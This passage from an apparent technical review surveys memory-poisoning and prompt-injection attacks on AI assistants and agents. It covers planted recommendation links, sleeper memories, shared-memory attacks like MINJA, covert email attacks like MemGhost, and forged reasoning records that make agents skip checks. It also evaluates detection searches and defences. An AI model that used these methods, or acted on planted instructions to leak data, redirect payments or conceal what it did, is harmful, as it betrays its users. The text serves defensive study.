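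These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many memories the assistants saved or how many answers changed, and its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. The number of distinct prompts is also a poor measure of scale, because a single prompt could have gone to one person or to a million. The true number of companies is probably well above 31, because a search of email can miss prompts that companies put on their websites.

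The OECD's incident monitor makes claims that go beyond this evidence. Its entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) says that the manipulation leads to indirect harm. The entry's AI-generated summary also puts the number of companies at over 50, apparently because it confuses companies with prompts.

### Whether the links and the memories work

Microsoft says the prompts run automatically when the user clicks. ChatGPT worked this way until OpenAI added protections in 2025. According to Tenable, these protections use a label that browsers attach to a request to show whether it came from another website.

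By early 2026, several assistants seem to have required a further step after the user clicked a link. ChatGPT only filled in the linked prompt, so eeriemyxi (2026), in *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query*, offered users a way to send it automatically. Jeloudev (2025), in *Copilot Web App*, complained that Copilot now displayed the linked prompt but left the chat box empty. Claude may display a security warning, according to *Share to AI*, a plugin that adds the buttons to websites. None of these accounts comes from the assistants' makers, but Microsoft also says that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot. An extra step may not stop many people, since someone who clicked a button for a summary will probably send the prompt.

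*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up measurement, and it tests what a memory does once it is in place. Six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions about the US midterm elections, and every model received the same ten search results for a given question. In some trials the model also received a one-sentence memory that the user likes to read a particular publisher. This made the publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. With a right-leaning publisher, the rate for GPT-6 Luna rose from 8% to 58%. The Claude models already cited most of the sources, so the preferred publisher mainly moved up the list. An unrelated memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

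Hagar's results show that one saved sentence can change which sources an assistant favours. But Hagar supplied the memory directly, which skips the step that assistants' makers have tried to block, and ran the models in research software instead of a commercial product. The memory also described the user's taste, and a sentence that calls a company authoritative might have more or less effect. Product recommendations might not follow the same pattern as news citations.

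There is more evidence on embedded text, though these studies did not test memory. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses and two smaller collections for instructions aimed at AI systems. They found about 1,500 meant to manipulate someone's reputation. In their tests of embedded instructions, models complied at most 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

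Embedded promotion can backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which models recommended wireless earbuds based on 40 documents, one of which contained a promotional instruction. With the instruction, the GPT models recommended the promoted brand 23 percentage points more often than without it. Claude Sonnet recommended it 18 points less often, and Claude Opus 46 points less often.

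### From technique codes to searches

Microsoft filed the behaviour under three codes from MITRE's catalogues of attack techniques. The first comes from ATT&CK, which covers attacks on computer systems in general, and the other two from ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI. The codes divide the attack into steps, and each step leaves traces in a different place:

| Technique code | What happens | Where a defender could look |
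|---|---|---|
| Malicious Link (T1204.001) | The user clicks the button | Messages and click records |
| LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | The link's prompt asks the assistant to remember the company | The text inside the link |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | The assistant saves the recommendation | The user's saved memories |

Microsoft published three searches that customers can run on their own records, one each for emails, Teams messages and clicks on links. Each search finds links to certain well-known assistants, extracts the prompt from each link, and checks it for the words "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite".

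The searches cover the first two rows of the table but not the third. A match means someone received or clicked a suspicious link. To find out whether the assistant saved anything, somebody has to check its memory. Microsoft and Rehberger both advise users to do this. Since ChatGPT now revises its own memories, a planted recommendation may no longer look like the sentence in the link.

### What the searches miss

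All the example prompts in Microsoft's report contain at least one of the seven words. This isn't a fair test, because Microsoft presumably chose the words with those prompts in mind. The sample links that Yesilyurt published eight months earlier are a better one. All five ask for a summary of an article and then promote Yesilyurt's website:

| Assistant | What else the link asks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
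| Claude | To remember the site in future conversations | Found |
| Perplexity | To cite the site in future answers | Found |
| ChatGPT | To associate the site with expertise, for future reference | Found, but only because of "future" |
| Google AI Mode | To remember the site as authoritative | Missed, because Google's search address isn't on the list |
| Grok | To note that the site is trusted | Missed, because the link goes through X and stores its prompt under a different name |

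Microsoft could fix both misses by adding to its lists. Changes of wording would be harder to keep up with, because the searches match whole words, so "trusted" doesn't match "trust". All seven words are also English, while the makers of *Share to AI* invite website owners to write prompts in any language. A search for "remember" won't find the Portuguese "lembra". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of ChatGPT users' logs, used separate lists of memory commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu for this reason.

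Word searches would miss some links. Yesilyurt recommends link shorteners for counting clicks, and a shortened link hides both the assistant's address and the prompt. Tenable describes a link whose prompt only requests a summary of a web page, and the hostile instructions are on that page. The searches would also miss embedded text in general and prompts that users paste in themselves.

The biggest gap in the three searches may be clicks on the buttons themselves. Two of the searches cover messages, and the third depends on Safe Links, a Microsoft feature that checks links in email and office software. A click in an ordinary web browser, such as the one Microsoft's hypothetical finance chief made on a blog, would normally not appear in these records. Microsoft says that customers can apply similar logic to browser histories and web traffic records, and a company worried about the buttons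 would probably do better to start there.

### What the searches flag by mistake

Many harmless buttons would not match the search. Yesilyurt's other samples ask an assistant to adapt a recipe, explain some code or plan a trip, and use none of the seven words. But a student's link that asks for a summary and a citation would match, and so would a link to an article about computer memory. The prompt usually includes the article's address, so an address ending in "the-future-of-baking" would trigger a match even if the button asked only for a summary.

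Microsoft gives no false-alarm rate, but other word searches suggest it could be high. Khodayari and colleagues used nearly 4,000 phrases to search Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed only 12,075 of 27,860 matches as instructions to AI systems. Google ran a similar scan and got an "overwhelming number of false positive detections", many of them in articles about prompt injection. In the ChatGPT logs, looser matching flagged questions such as "do you remember the news?", while stricter matching missed obvious typing errors.

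These rates may not apply to links, since few people have an innocent reason to send a colleague a prompt that calls a company authoritative. "Remember" together with "trusted" or "authoritative" is probably much stronger evidence of a planted recommendation than "future" alone, so a security team could review links with that combination first.

### Attack or aggressive marketing

Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that stays on a computer and shows ads its owner never agreed to. A planted memory also stays with the user and keeps promoting the same brand. Even some of the marketing press sided with Microsoft. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) calls the companies "spammers". Microsoft also sees a risk that the companies may not intend. Many of their sites have comment sections, and an assistant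 that has learned to trust a site may also trust strangers' comments there.

Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, defends the buttons in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*. Markee agrees that hidden instructions are deceptive, but considers a visible prompt closer to a bookmark, because users can edit or ignore it and it affects only their own assistant. Readers also use the buttons for ordinary tasks. On one food blog, they clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for summaries.

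The two sides disagree about some links. Markee's example of an acceptable prompt asks the assistant to associate a recipe site with expertise in air fryer cod "for future reference". This is nearly the same wording as Yesilyurt's ChatGPT link, and Microsoft's searches would flag Markee's prompt.

The bookmark comparison is fair when the user knows about the request, as with a button labelled "Remember this site". Users who click "Summarize with AI" are unlikely to notice the request, even if the full prompt appears in the message box, because few will proofread a prompt that they think only asks for a summary. A bookmark also only helps a reader return to a site, while a planted memory can lead the assistant to recommend the site whenever the reader asks a related question.

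Consent also depends on how the assistant handles links. When ChatGPT still sent linked prompts automatically, users couldn't edit them first, so even an openly worded link gave them little choice. Microsoft's searches can't show whether a particular link is deceptive, because they cover the prompt but not the button's label.

Search companies classify the cases in between as spam and have rules for them. SecurityWeek reported that Google scanned the web for embedded instructions and found search engine optimisation, pranks and some malicious attacks. Microsoft's guidelines for website owners mentioned prompt injection only briefly until February 2026, when Microsoft added a full section on it that covers both Bing and Copilot, according to Search Engine Journal.

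On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policy covers attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Google Search, but it added no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policy applies only to Google Search, so it doesn't cover a flour brand that plants a recommendation in the memory of a customer's ChatGPT.

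## Sleeper memory poisoning: from planting to effect

Microsoft's figures cover only attempts to plant memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka et al., May 2026) reports how often such attempts succeed in experiments. The researchers call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because a false memory can sit unused until the user asks about something related.

The attacker controls only a piece of outside text that the user has the assistant read, such as a document, a web page or a code repository. The attacker can't read or change the memory store, doesn't know what is already in it, and takes no part in the later conversations. If the bakery's owner uploads a stranger's price list, the stranger can influence the assistant only through the text of that list.

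The hostile text gets the assistant to record something false about the user. The researchers used one template for every document and every false memory. They developed it on some models and then tested it on six others, so an attacker wouldn't need to refine it on the victim's assistant.

### Saving the false memory

Pulipaka and colleagues made 700 test cases, each pairing a false memory with a realistic document such as a news article, a legal filing or code. In 500 cases, the memory was meant to change the assistant's answers, for example by inventing a favourite brand or a health condition. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does, such as where it uploads the user's files. A language model judged whether the saved entry kept the attacker's meaning.

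The highest saving rates were for memories meant to change answers. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of them, Kimi-K2.6 95.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64.2%. For memories meant to change actions, the rates were 91.5%, 81.0%, and 6.5%, respectively.

In these tests the model saved memories with its own tool. When a separate memory manager saved them instead, most rates were lower, and GPT-5.5's fell to 75.0% for answers and 46.5% for actions. The researchers attribute this to the two steps then required, since the assistant has to repeat the false memory in its reply and the manager has to select it for storage. This partly makes up for the fact that such managers act only after the hostile text has arrived.

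A failed attack doesn't always alert the user. When GPT-5.4 saved nothing, it nearly always answered the user's question without mentioning the hostile text. Claude openly refused in 42% of the failed attacks that targeted its answers and 61% of those that targeted its actions, which alerts the user to a problem with the document.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of four public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the false memories, Kimi saved 22, and Gemini saved 16. All of these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that the laboratory resembled the real products fairly well, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

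### From a saved memory to a changed answer

The researchers then tested whether the assistant would retrieve the false memory and rely on it in new conversations without the hostile document. Half of the later requests were related to the false memory.

The table shows results for related requests, with about 100 false memories per row. Each model saved the memories with its own tool, and a separate model then chose which ones to load. Some saving rates differ from the earlier results. For GPT-5.5 and actions, for example, the rate is 79% here but was 91.5% earlier.

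| Model | Meant to change | Saved | Retrieved, if saved | Used, if retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Answers | 94% | 96% | 46% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | Answers | 100% | 95% | 61% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Answers | 72% | 88% | 83% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Answers | 92% | 97% | 83% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Answers | 99% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | Actions | 81% | 90% | 86% | 63% |
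| GPT-5.5 | Actions | 79% | 99% | 83% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Actions | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Actions | 65% | 97% | 95% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Actions | 83% | 98% | 81% | 66% |

The last column is the product of the three before it. For GPT-5.5's answers, that is $1.00 \times 0.95 \times 0.61 \approx 0.58$.

When the attack targeted answers, GPT-5.4 saved far more of the false memories than Claude did but relied on them much less often, so the whole attack succeeded less often against GPT-5.4. Ranking the two models by saving rate alone would therefore put them in the wrong order. When the attack targeted actions, Claude's resistance came entirely from the saving stage. It saved only three of the false memories, and it retrieved and acted on all three. Three cases are too few to estimate its retrieval and action rates.

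To get around this problem, the researchers gave every model the false memory in another test, whether or not the model would have saved it. When the request was related to the memory, agents acted on it in 60% (Claude) to 89% (Gemini) of cases. The abstract highlights this range, and the introduction calls the figures retrieval rates, but the results show that they measure how often agents used the memory after retrieving it.

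The attack succeeded much less often on unrelated requests, completing all three stages at most 1% of the time for answers and 5% for actions. The researchers think a false memory works best when it looks like useful background to the task, such as a preference or a constraint, because the model can follow it and still seem to be doing what the user asked.

Some of the memories that were hardest to plant were among the most influential once saved. When using their own tools, all six models saved invented personal facts less often than brand preferences or political views. Yet once saved, these facts influenced 40% of answers on average, nearly as many as planted brand preferences did. Instructions to leak data were also among the harder memories to plant, but every model followed them more often than any other kind of planted instruction. A model may reject such an instruction in a stranger's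 document but follow it once it is stored as the user's own habit.

### How the choice of memories affects the risk

The low rates for unrelated requests depend partly on how the product selects memories. In the main test, the separate model usually left out a false memory unrelated to the request. When all saved memories were loaded, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each carried out the planted action in 11% of unrelated tasks, compared with 3% and 2% when a separate model selected them.

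Pulipaka and colleagues also tested similarity search on stores of 40 to 60 memories. The search always returned a fixed number of entries, however poor the match. For memories meant to change answers, cutting that number from 15 to 5 lowered the retrieval rate on unrelated requests from 34–44% to 3–6%.

The same change made almost no difference for memories meant to alter an agent's actions. With only five entries, the search still returned the false memory for at least 98% of unrelated requests. The researchers attribute this to wording, because most requests to an agent resemble instructions about how to work. An agent that searches its memory this way may therefore load a planted instruction for nearly every task.

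### The chance of an effect over ten conversations

The attacker needs to succeed only once, and a saved memory gets a new chance in each later conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant saves a false memory 90% of the time, and that a saved memory then has an independent 30% chance of affecting each later conversation. The chance of at least one effect in ten conversations is

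$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.7^{10}) \approx 0.87.$$

The term $0.7^{10}$, about 3%, is the chance that a saved memory affects none of the ten conversations. The total chance of an effect can't rise above 90%, however many conversations follow, because in the other 10% of cases there is no false memory to retrieve.

The conversations are unlikely to be independent, mainly because one person's requests tend to be about the same things. A false memory about flour suppliers, for example, could mislead a baker every week but never affect a translator. Suppose instead that 30% of users always ask about the subject of the false memory and are affected every time, while the other 70% never do. An average conversation after a successful save still has a 30% chance of being affected, but the chance that a given user sees any effect in ten conversations is only $0.9 \times 0.3$, or 27%.

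The chance that a planted memory takes effect can also change over time. The user may notice the first strange answer and delete the memory, or newer memories may crowd it out. The memory can also spread. Yang and colleagues describe how an agent that follows a planted instruction may record what it did, creating a second entry that would preserve the instruction even if the original were deleted.

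They therefore report two measures: the share of test runs in which the attack affected at least one later session, and the share of all later tasks that it affected. In the invented example with independent conversations, the first is 87% and the second is 27%. In the example with two kinds of user, both are 27%. A single success rate would hide the difference between an attack that affects most users occasionally and one that affects a few users constantly.

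### MINJA: an attacker who shares the victim's memory

Some agents keep one memory for all their users. A hospital might do this with an assistant that looks up patient records, so that each member of staff benefits from questions others have asked. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how an ordinary user could poison such an agent's memory just by asking questions, an attack the paper calls MINJA. The attacker can't edit the memory directly or change other users' questions.

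The agent saves past questions with the reasoning it used to answer them, and retrieves similar ones as worked examples. The attacker asks about one patient and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under another patient's number, and the agent saves its mistaken reasoning. Over several questions, the attacker shortens the explanation until the saved question looks ordinary. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve the bad example and return the second patient's data.

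Dong and colleagues tested agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o that handled hospital records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions. They used six set-ups, each with nine pairs of a victim term and a substitute, and the attacker asked 10 or 15 questions for each pair. On average, 98.2% of these questions produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of the later test questions led to the false reasoning. Across set-ups, the average for the test questions ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

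Genuine records can weaken the attack by taking up some of the few places among the retrieved examples. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the success rate for patient numbers fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The success rate stayed above 80% in the other two set-ups.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop in MINJA's success rate with far fewer genuine records. Against GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but under 7% when it started with six genuine records. Two of those six were about the victim patient, whereas none of the ordinary questions in the original study mentioned the victim. A few records on the same subject may therefore protect better than many on other subjects. The retest used only one pair of patients and a cruder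 search that compared spelling, so its exact figures may not carry over to other agents.

*MemPoison* (2026) reports that MINJA works less well on memory systems that extract and rewrite what they store, because the rewritten entry may lose part of the reasoning the attack depends on.

### MemGhost: one email to an agent that keeps notes

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) describes MemGhost, an attack on agents that read the user's inbox and keep notes for later sessions. The attacker can't use the victim's agent, but sends it a single email and never learns what the agent did with it.

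The researchers trained a small model to write these emails by having it practise on a local imitation of such an agent. An attack counts as a success only if the agent saves the false memory, its visible reply doesn't reveal the attack, and the memory changes the agent's behaviour in a later session. *Hidden in Memory* doesn't set the condition about the visible reply.

They used 52 of their 108 test cases for training and the other 56 for the final test. With GPT-5.4 in the open-source agent OpenClaw, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the agent checked the inbox in the background and 75.0% when the user had asked it to. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in an agent built with Anthropic's developer kit, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. Across all six models, success rates ranged from 21.4% to 91.1%.

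The lowest rate was for MiniMax-M2.5 when the user was present. The model still saved the false memory in 98.2% of these cases, but it tended to write out its reasoning in the reply, where the user could read it. Zhang and colleagues warn that users may find such attacks harder to notice as agents become better at working without commentary.

Users can regain some of this visibility by asking the agent to report what it did. When the request to check the inbox included this instruction, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8% (one case in 56), mostly because the attack was no longer secret. GPT-5.4 still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory changed later behaviour in 48.2%, so the user would have to read the report and delete the entry.

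The researchers chose their cases in a way that raises the headline rate. They wrote 200 cases, put each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour. They then reported the 87.5% rate for the same agent and model. If the 92 discarded cases would all have failed, the rate over the full set would be about 47%. The researchers also assumed that the email had already got past any spam filter.

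### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The table sets the three attacks side by side. Its rates for sleeper memory poisoning cover only later requests related to the false memory.

| | Sleeper memory poisoning | MINJA | MemGhost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Writes something the user has the assistant read | Uses the same agent as the victim | Sends the victim an email |
| Memory affected | The victim's own | Shared by all users | The victim's own |
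| Attempts | One document | 10 or 15 questions | One email |
| Test size | About 100 memories per model and type | Nine pairs in each of six set-ups | 56 cases per model and mode |
| False memory saved | 3–100% | 96–100% | 52–98% |
| Final success | 3–74% | 57–99% | 21–91% |
| Must the user not notice? | No | No | Yes |

MINJA has the highest rates at both ends of its range, but this doesn't make it the most dangerous attack. The attacker had 10 or 15 attempts for each target and could read the agent's replies. MINJA was also tested on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much older than the models in the other two studies. The MemGhost attacker had one attempt and had to keep the attack hidden, but the researchers had removed the cases in which the false memory had no effect.

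Two of the studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, but even its results can't be compared fairly between them. In *Hidden in Memory*, it saved 64.2% of the false memories meant to change answers and 6.5% of those meant to change actions. In the MemGhost tests, it saved 73.2% when working in the background and 51.8% when the user was present. Email could be a better route than a document, but the studies also differed in the false memories, the hostile text and the software around the model.

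The same model can save false memories at different rates depending on the software around it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in set-ups that imitated ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each with its own system instructions, memory tool and way of presenting documents. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory in the ChatGPT set-up but fewer in the other two. A company that puts the same model in its own application would therefore have to measure the rate again.

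A defender can more usefully ask who could get the access each attack requires. MINJA requires access to an agent with shared memory, so it doesn't threaten an assistant that keeps each user's memory separate unless the attacker gets into the victim's account. Sleeper memory poisoning requires the user to bring the hostile text to the assistant. MemGhost requires only an email address and an agent that reads the inbox. An attacker who emailed 10,000 people and succeeded with 3% would still poison the memories of 300 people's agents.

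## A classification of memory poisoning by how entries get written

Hostile text can get into an agent's memory in several ways, and a defence that blocks one may not block the others. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies memory poisoning by how the text gets saved. The paper assumes an attacker who can only put text where an agent will read it, such as in a web page, document or email, and who can't access the memory store directly, pose as the user or find out which model the agent uses.

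### Channels, vulnerabilities and attack classes

An agent can write to memory through four channels, which differ in what prompts it to save something and what determines the content:

- Instruction: some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as told.
- Policy: the system instructions tell the agent to save, for example, anything important, and the model decides what qualifies.
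- Compaction: the context window fills up or the session ends, and the model saves a summary. (Anthropic's compaction only keeps one session going, but some agents put the summary into saved memory.)
- Skill creation: the agent finishes a task and writes up the steps as a procedure for similar tasks.

The channel doesn't depend on who wrote the text. If the bakery's owner asks the agent to turn a finished task into a skill, that counts as the instruction channel because the agent is following an instruction.

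Dash and colleagues trace the danger to nine vulnerabilities in the model, its prompts and the system around it:

| Code | Vulnerability | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | The model can't reliably tell instructions from data | Instruction |
| M2 | The model loses track of which source a statement came from | Policy, compaction |
| P1 | The saving policy is vague | Policy |
| P2 | The compaction prompt treats trusted and untrusted text alike | Compaction |
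| S1 | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and storage | Instruction, policy, compaction |
| S2 | Text from all sources shares one context window | Instruction, policy, compaction |
| S3 | An outsider can set off compaction by supplying a long text | Compaction |
| S4 | Nothing checks a new skill before the agent stores it | Skill creation |
| S5 | The agent refines its skills and trusts any step that ran without error | Skill creation |

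The last of these can make an attack worse over time, because later steps of a skill may come to depend on the hostile step.

Six classes of attack exploit these vulnerabilities:

| Attack class | What the hostile text looks like | Channel | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | An instruction to remember something | Instruction | M1, S1, S2 |
| Conditional command insertion | An instruction that takes effect when the user says something like "yes" | Instruction | M1, S1, S2 |
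| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | One claim repeated until it seems important | Compaction | M2, P2, S3 |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | An ordinary fact or user preference | Policy | M2, P1, S1 |
| False precedent insertion | A record of a past task that went well | Policy | M2, P1, S1 |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A useful procedure with one hostile step | Skill creation | S4, S5 |

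The delayed attack on Gemini, which waited for the user's next ordinary reply, is a conditional command insertion.

Dash and colleagues describe the first three classes as having a strong signal, meaning wording or a pattern that a filter could find. The other three have a weak signal because the text looks legitimate.

Two pairs of classes have identical entries in the last two columns, so channels and vulnerabilities alone would give only four groups. The form of the text separates the classes in each pair, but it doesn't always determine the class. The paper's examples of a false precedent and a hostile skill are nearly identical logs of a successful set-up, in which one step fetches a file from the attacker's server. One agent would store the log as a past experience, while another would turn it into a skill. A defender therefore has to know how an agent saves memories before working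 out which classes apply to it.

### What MPBench measured

To test the six classes, the researchers built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples. They ran the attacks on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B and their own default settings. OpenClaw doesn't create skills in this way, so they tested it on only five classes.

MPBench counts an attack as successful if the hostile instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in memory when the task ends. The agent then gets a related request in a new session, and a language model judges whether the response follows the planted instruction. MPBench calls the rate at which it does "retrieval success", although it measures behaviour, and calculates it only for attacks whose instruction was saved. The "Both" columns below show this rate multiplied by the share of attacks whose instruction was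 saved.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: saved | Used, if saved | Both | Hermes: saved | Used, if saved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Conditional command | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Compaction | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| Fact injection | 8% | 6% | under 1% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False precedent | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
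| Skill procedure | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 5% | 67% | 65% | 43% |

The whole attack succeeded about eight times as often against Hermes as against OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute this to how readily each agent saves and retrieves memories. Hermes has a looser saving policy and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into the system instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model decides to search it.

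This explanation is plausible, but two agents are too few to establish a general rule, especially when they differ in several ways. The test also simplifies how agents receive hostile text. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers put this text next to the user's request in a block labelled as untrusted. Agents may be more careful with such a block than with a page they have opened themselves.

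### The same question with five memory systems

Yang and colleagues' MemoryDojo benchmark offers a broader comparison, giving one agent five memory systems. In the hardest test, each memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation when the hostile text arrived. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, then worked through a series of tasks before answering a question about the old conversations.

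| Memory system | Questions about old conversations answered correctly | Runs with at least one affected later task | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 77% | 31% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 75% | 45% | 5.3% |
| Graphiti | 70% | 13% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 64% | 22% | 2.6% |

The two systems that remembered best were also the easiest to poison, which supports the finding from MPBench. But systems that remembered less were not always safer, since Mem0 remembered least and was still more vulnerable than Graphiti or Letta.

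Graphiti saved the hostile text in every run but retrieved it for only 5% of later tasks. It stores whole sessions but returns short facts extracted from them, and those facts can omit the hostile instruction. The saving rate is therefore a poor measure of risk in a design like this.

Letta's result complicates the explanation for Hermes. Letta also loads a small core memory into every session, but it retrieved the hostile text for 56% of later tasks in tests without the old conversations and 8% in tests with them. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories may affect what gets into the core memory. If so, automatic loading is most dangerous when there is little else to fill the space. New users may therefore be at greater risk than the average figures show. MINJA similarly worked best on memories with few genuine records.

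### Attacks that fit the scheme and attacks that strain it

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe GhostWriter, an attack on office assistants through disguised emails and calendar invitations. They wrote each hostile text in two versions, one that gives orders and one that politely states false facts. These correspond closely to explicit command insertion and fact injection.

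The four channels fit the GhostWriter study less well. Most of its five memory systems keep something from every interaction, and together they saved about 98% of the polite versions. In each channel, something makes the agent decide to save, so none quite describes an agent that saves everything. A stricter definition of "important" in the system instructions would not change what such an agent saves.

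Two unrelated papers from 2026 are called *MemPoison*. The May paper describes an attack designed for memory systems that extract and rewrite what they store. It ties a false claim to a trigger, a short phrase made to resemble a name because rewriting tends to keep names. The false memory stays unused until a later request contains the trigger. On Mem0, the attack succeeded 91–95% of the time in three kinds of agent. Simply putting the phrase next to the claim never worked, because Mem0 dropped the phrase or stored the two separately.

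This attack is a fact injection when the agent saves the entry. But the classification has no category for a trigger that works at retrieval, even though the trigger determines whether the entry ever does harm. Conditional command insertion also depends on particular words, but those words make the agent save the entry rather than use it.

The July paper's benchmark, *MemPoison*, contains 1,227 attacks at three levels of difficulty. Some use one openly harmful entry, some combine several entries, and some use a dormant entry that matters only in a certain context. In the bakery's case, a stranger could plant three statements at different times: the flour supplier has two bank accounts, payments to the newer one clear faster, and the newer one has a certain number. Together they redirect the owner's payments, although none of them contains a request.

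The benchmark measures how far such entries depend on each other. Let $r$ be the agent's reply with all the retrieved memories, $r_{-i}$ its reply without entry $i$, and $d$ the difference between two replies. Then

$$\Delta_i = d(r, r_{-i}), \qquad \Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - d(r, r_{-ij}).$$

Let $d$ be 1 when the reply changes from poisoned to clean and 0 when it stays the same. If an attack needs both entries, removing either one or both gives $d = 1$, so $\Omega_{ij} = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If only one entry does the harm, $\Omega_{ij} = 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. The benchmark's attacks with several entries averaged 0.18, so their entries depended on each other, but far less than in the ideal case where both are needed.

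Dash and colleagues define an attack as one hostile text and one instruction that the attacker wants stored in memory. MPBench would therefore count the three-part attack on the bakery as a failure, since no single entry contains the instruction. The same problem arises with *MemIncept*, which generates a set of harmless-looking queries that together bias the agent.

FARMA, which forges records of an agent's own reasoning, fits this classification worst. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks patient data before importing it into a clinical database. The forged records state that an earlier stage has already done the checks, so the agent skips them. Further records cite the first ones as precedent, which makes skipping the checks look like established practice. Success rates reached 100% against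 agents without defences.

The forged records resemble false precedents, but they don't come through any of the four channels. Karamchandani and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to the memory store, for example through a compromised plugin or a store that several agents share. Dash and colleagues exclude direct access and shared stores, so MINJA is outside their scheme too. A company whose agents share a memory would need to add at least one channel to the scheme.

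### Defences before saving

Existing prompt injection filters catch only some memory poisoning attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to inspect incoming text. It caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless examples. The other three caught between 23% and 52%, and two of them flagged about half of the harmless examples. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning didn't help, but retraining CommandSans, one of the two filters with many false alarms, cut its false alarms from 45% to 9% and raised its detection rate to 61%, a bigger improvement than the paper suggests.

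Detection rates depend heavily on wording. PromptArmor caught 84% of the attacks with a strong signal but only 43% of those with a weak one. In the GhostWriter tests, it caught 85% of the texts that gave orders and 6% of the polite ones.

A second approach checks the proposed memory instead of the incoming text. The *MemPoison* benchmark tested several such defences, along with other types, on ten models. The table gives the share of answers that the attack changed and the share of tasks that the agents completed correctly with no attack.

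| Defence | Correct with no attack | One harmful entry | Several entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Input moderation | 94% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| Consistency check before saving | 94% | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model as judge before saving | 94% | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Source reliability at retrieval | 94% | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Combined defence | 94% | 4% | 12% | 14% |
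| Standard perplexity filter | 61% | 50% | 45% | 69% |

The consistency check stopped nearly all attacks with one harmful entry but missed many of the others. Such misses are hard to avoid when a check examines one entry at a time, because the harm appears only once the agent combines the entries or encounters the right context. Input moderation, which Sunil and colleagues had proposed for agents with memory, has the same problem.

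Most of these defences reduce performance on ordinary tasks by a percentage point or less. That seems low, perhaps because the short test cases give a defence few chances to reject a memory that would have been useful months later. The perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, lost a third of the correct answers and stopped very few attacks. The *MemPoison* attack also survived this kind of filter. Tightening the threshold cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 40%, but it also reduced the agent's accuracy from 86% to 71%.

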